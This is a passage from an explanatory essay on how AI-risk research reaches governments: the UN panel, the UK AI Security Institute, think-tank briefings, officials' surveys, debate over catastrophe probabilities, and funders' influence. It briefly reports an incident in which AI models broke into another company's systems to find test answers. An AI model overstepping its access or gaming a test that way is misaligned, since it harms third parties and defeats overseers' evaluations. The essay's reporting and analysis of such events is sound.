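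The section also gives two inconsistent figures for the possible growth in training computation by 2030, which could mislead an official reading in a hurry. The figure is 125-fold in the opening summary and about 3,000-fold in the main text. At the fivefold yearly growth that the text describes, 125-fold is three years' growth and 3,000-fold is about five years'.

The UN now has a scientific panel that can respond faster, with Bengio as a co-chair. According to the United Nations, the panel plans annual reports and shorter briefs on particular themes. In September 2026, it presented the General Assembly with a report on a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the panel defined loss of control as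 a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, and warned that stopping this attack didn't show that people could stop the next one.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain also has its own researchers at the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. They test advanced models, sometimes before release, but they depend on AI companies' cooperation and can't stop a release.

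When research is done inside government, civil servants can discuss a secret draft with the institute's staff and get an answer the same day. But ministers can change the questions the institute studies. When they renamed it, they said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

The institute also pays outsiders. In 2023 its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, brought in ARC Evals, the group that became METR, to help assess models. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with money from several partners. It offered researchers up to £1 million each, through a process much like a foundation's request for proposals.

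The International AI Safety Report is also commissioned work. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the staff who run it, based partly at the institute, until the participating countries find the project a permanent international home. The British Crown owns the copyright, but the writers had full control of the content. OpenAI had much more power under its contract for FrontierMath, so ownership alone is a poor guide to a researcher's independence.

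Some of the AI Security Institute's expertise came from the research groups it now pays or consults. Jade Leung was part of the team that launched the AI governance programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. GovAI, which grew out of that programme, describes her as the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She can therefore bring ideas from Oxford to the prime minister without anyone citing a paper.

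### Briefings by think tanks

Officials also ask think tanks for advice directly. In 2025, GovAI received a growing number of requests from governments and AI companies. It gave the European Commission expert opinions on which systems the EU's AI Act covers, and lent staff to Britain's science department and the OECD.

GovAI's closed events let officials speak more freely. In September 2025, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group invited 10 to 15 experts to discuss Britain's position on AI, including whether it could mediate between the United States and China. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Officials can admit doubts in such a meeting, but nobody can later trace a policy change to it.

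GovAI's report on AI and bioterrorism, by Luca Righetti, shows what a think tank can add to a company's test results. A company may find that its model helps people work with viruses, but an official can't tell from the score how many people might die. Righetti assumed that AI would add ten percentage points to the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%.

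Righetti estimated an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, a loss he valued at about $100 billion a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An official can compare these figures with the cost of a safeguard. One that removed a tenth of the added risk would be worth about $10 billion a year. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about science graduates. Righetti's reviewers gave similar central estimates but were very uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for epidemics are of similar size, but Righetti helped to write that study too, so the two aren't fully independent.

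The Forecasting Research Institute says it has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office (which estimates what proposed American laws would cost), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which tests AI models) and Britain's science department, and remains in contact with all three. It also says it has advised senior American national security officials, some of whom became interested when its tests suggested that AI would soon catch up with the best human forecasters.

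Outsiders can check very little of this. The institute says it can't share many details, and it names no decision that these officials made differently. They may have listened to the presentations without changing anything. A journalist could request records from the British department or the American testing centre, although both can withhold some policy advice. The American freedom of information law doesn't cover the Congressional Budget Office, because it is part of Congress.

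The forecasting institute's contacts may also have been fairly narrow. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker from the forecasting institute says people in American national security had been very difficult to reach. Briefing a few senior officials is easier than getting a hundred to fill in a survey, so both statements can be true.

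### What officials consult and believe

Officials increasingly consult AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* describes a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In the survey, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and now level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI every day. The most common uses are background research on policy (42%) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40%).

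Many officials may come across a think tank's work as a few sentences in a chatbot's answer. That favours researchers who publish their findings openly and state them clearly, since a chatbot can't summarise a private briefing it has no access to. It also makes influence harder to trace, because officials may never learn whose research the answer drew on.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a second survey, on what officials believe. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question 111 people between April and July. Of these, 87% had worked or were still working for the US government.

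| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When will there be a system resembling artificial general intelligence? | 63% expected one by 2032, and 80% by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median of 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Is the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level you would accept? | Yes, for 61% of those who answered both questions needed to work this out |
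| Who should decide whether to use nuclear weapons? | 96% said a human must |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing Metaculus and the AI Futures Project. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a much later date, in the 2050s. The panel used a demanding definition, so differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Even so, forecasts vary enough that an official could find a forecaster to support almost any date.

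More than 93% of the people surveyed had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results are better evidence of what Washington's AI specialists think than of what the average official thinks. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, supported the survey.

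The press release for the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), changed the meaning of the 33% figure. It says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave, so the median respondent did not expect this to happen.

### Are probabilities of catastrophe any use to a government?

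Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind researchers or companies using these estimates. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that "experts say 10%" isn't one unless the experts can explain how they arrived at it.

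An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past ones, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rely on personal judgment, and they vary enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

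A forecaster's good track record is little evidence that her estimates of very rare disasters are accurate. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and she says 1%. On average, this ten-thousandfold exaggeration worsens her Brier score on that question by only about 0.0001, which is too small to notice among her results on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, even under generous assumptions, it would take roughly a trillion forecasts to detect a habit of never going below 1%.

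They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in AI safety a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to lean towards the top of her range.

That last point is weaker than it looks. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, these rules reward her for reporting the average, about 1%. An official weighing costs against benefits also needs the average, because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the risk is 2%.

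A reader of the essay questioned how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that do good if it is high.

An employee of Metaculus, which sells forecasts, defended probabilities by arguing that they let people see who turns out to be right. This works for events due in the next few years, but it can't work for extinction, the case the essay is about.

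Another reader pointed out that a single probability of AI catastrophe already includes a guess about what governments will do. Similarly, if everyone expects astronomers to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid is almost zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Even with better forecasters, an official deciding on a policy would need two estimates of the risk, one with the policy and one without it.

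Such estimates can be useful even when very rough. Suppose Righetti's figure is ten times too high, so the added risk costs $10 billion a year instead of $100 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk for $1 billion a year would still be well worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like this, which make sense across a wide range of estimates. A ban on developing more capable AI is much harder to justify this way, because it would cost far more and its value depends heavily on which estimate is right.

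Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, since people can check them. Officials should be cautious about these forecasts, because the ones checked so far have repeatedly underestimated AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but in the tournament that included both groups, AI's progress surprised the experts less than the superforecasters.

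### Who paid for Washington's advisers

The other objection concerns who pays the advisers. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing and towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to one of those companies, as Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

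Horizon replied that it didn't choose fellows for their views on AI risk or direct them to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

RAND is a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October, and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3 needed. Politico described these reporting rules as close to Open Philanthropy's priorities.

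RAND answered that it exists to inform policymakers and that funders don't control its findings. Open Philanthropy later cited RAND's reassuring study of AI and biological weapons as an example of how it funds people who reach different conclusions.

The dispute is therefore about whether the money changed the advice. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, so the $15 million was less than 5% of its income, though probably a much larger share of its spending on AI. Officials also had reasons to consult RAND that were unrelated to the money. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and had earlier run the intelligence research agency that funded Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

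A funder can tilt the advice officials hear just by choosing whom to support. If a funder supports researchers who worry about catastrophe, and nobody pays for as many who worry about discrimination by algorithms, officials will hear more about catastrophe. Neither RAND's rules on independence nor Horizon's policy on choosing fellows deals with this.

The reporting rule ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ operations, so the rule would apply to more models today than it did while in force.

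Without the fellows and think tanks that philanthropists fund, many offices would have to rely more on companies, so the advice officials get still wouldn't be neutral. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained that the government depends on "industry voices" and has no independent way to evaluate what they say. Cybersecurity Dive reports that respondents also feared regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

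Governments could pay for more expertise themselves, as Britain has done. They could also publish who pays each outside adviser, and keep dated drafts of the rules those advisers work on. The drafts of Biden's order might show whether officials had chosen the reporting rule before they called RAND or RAND suggested it.
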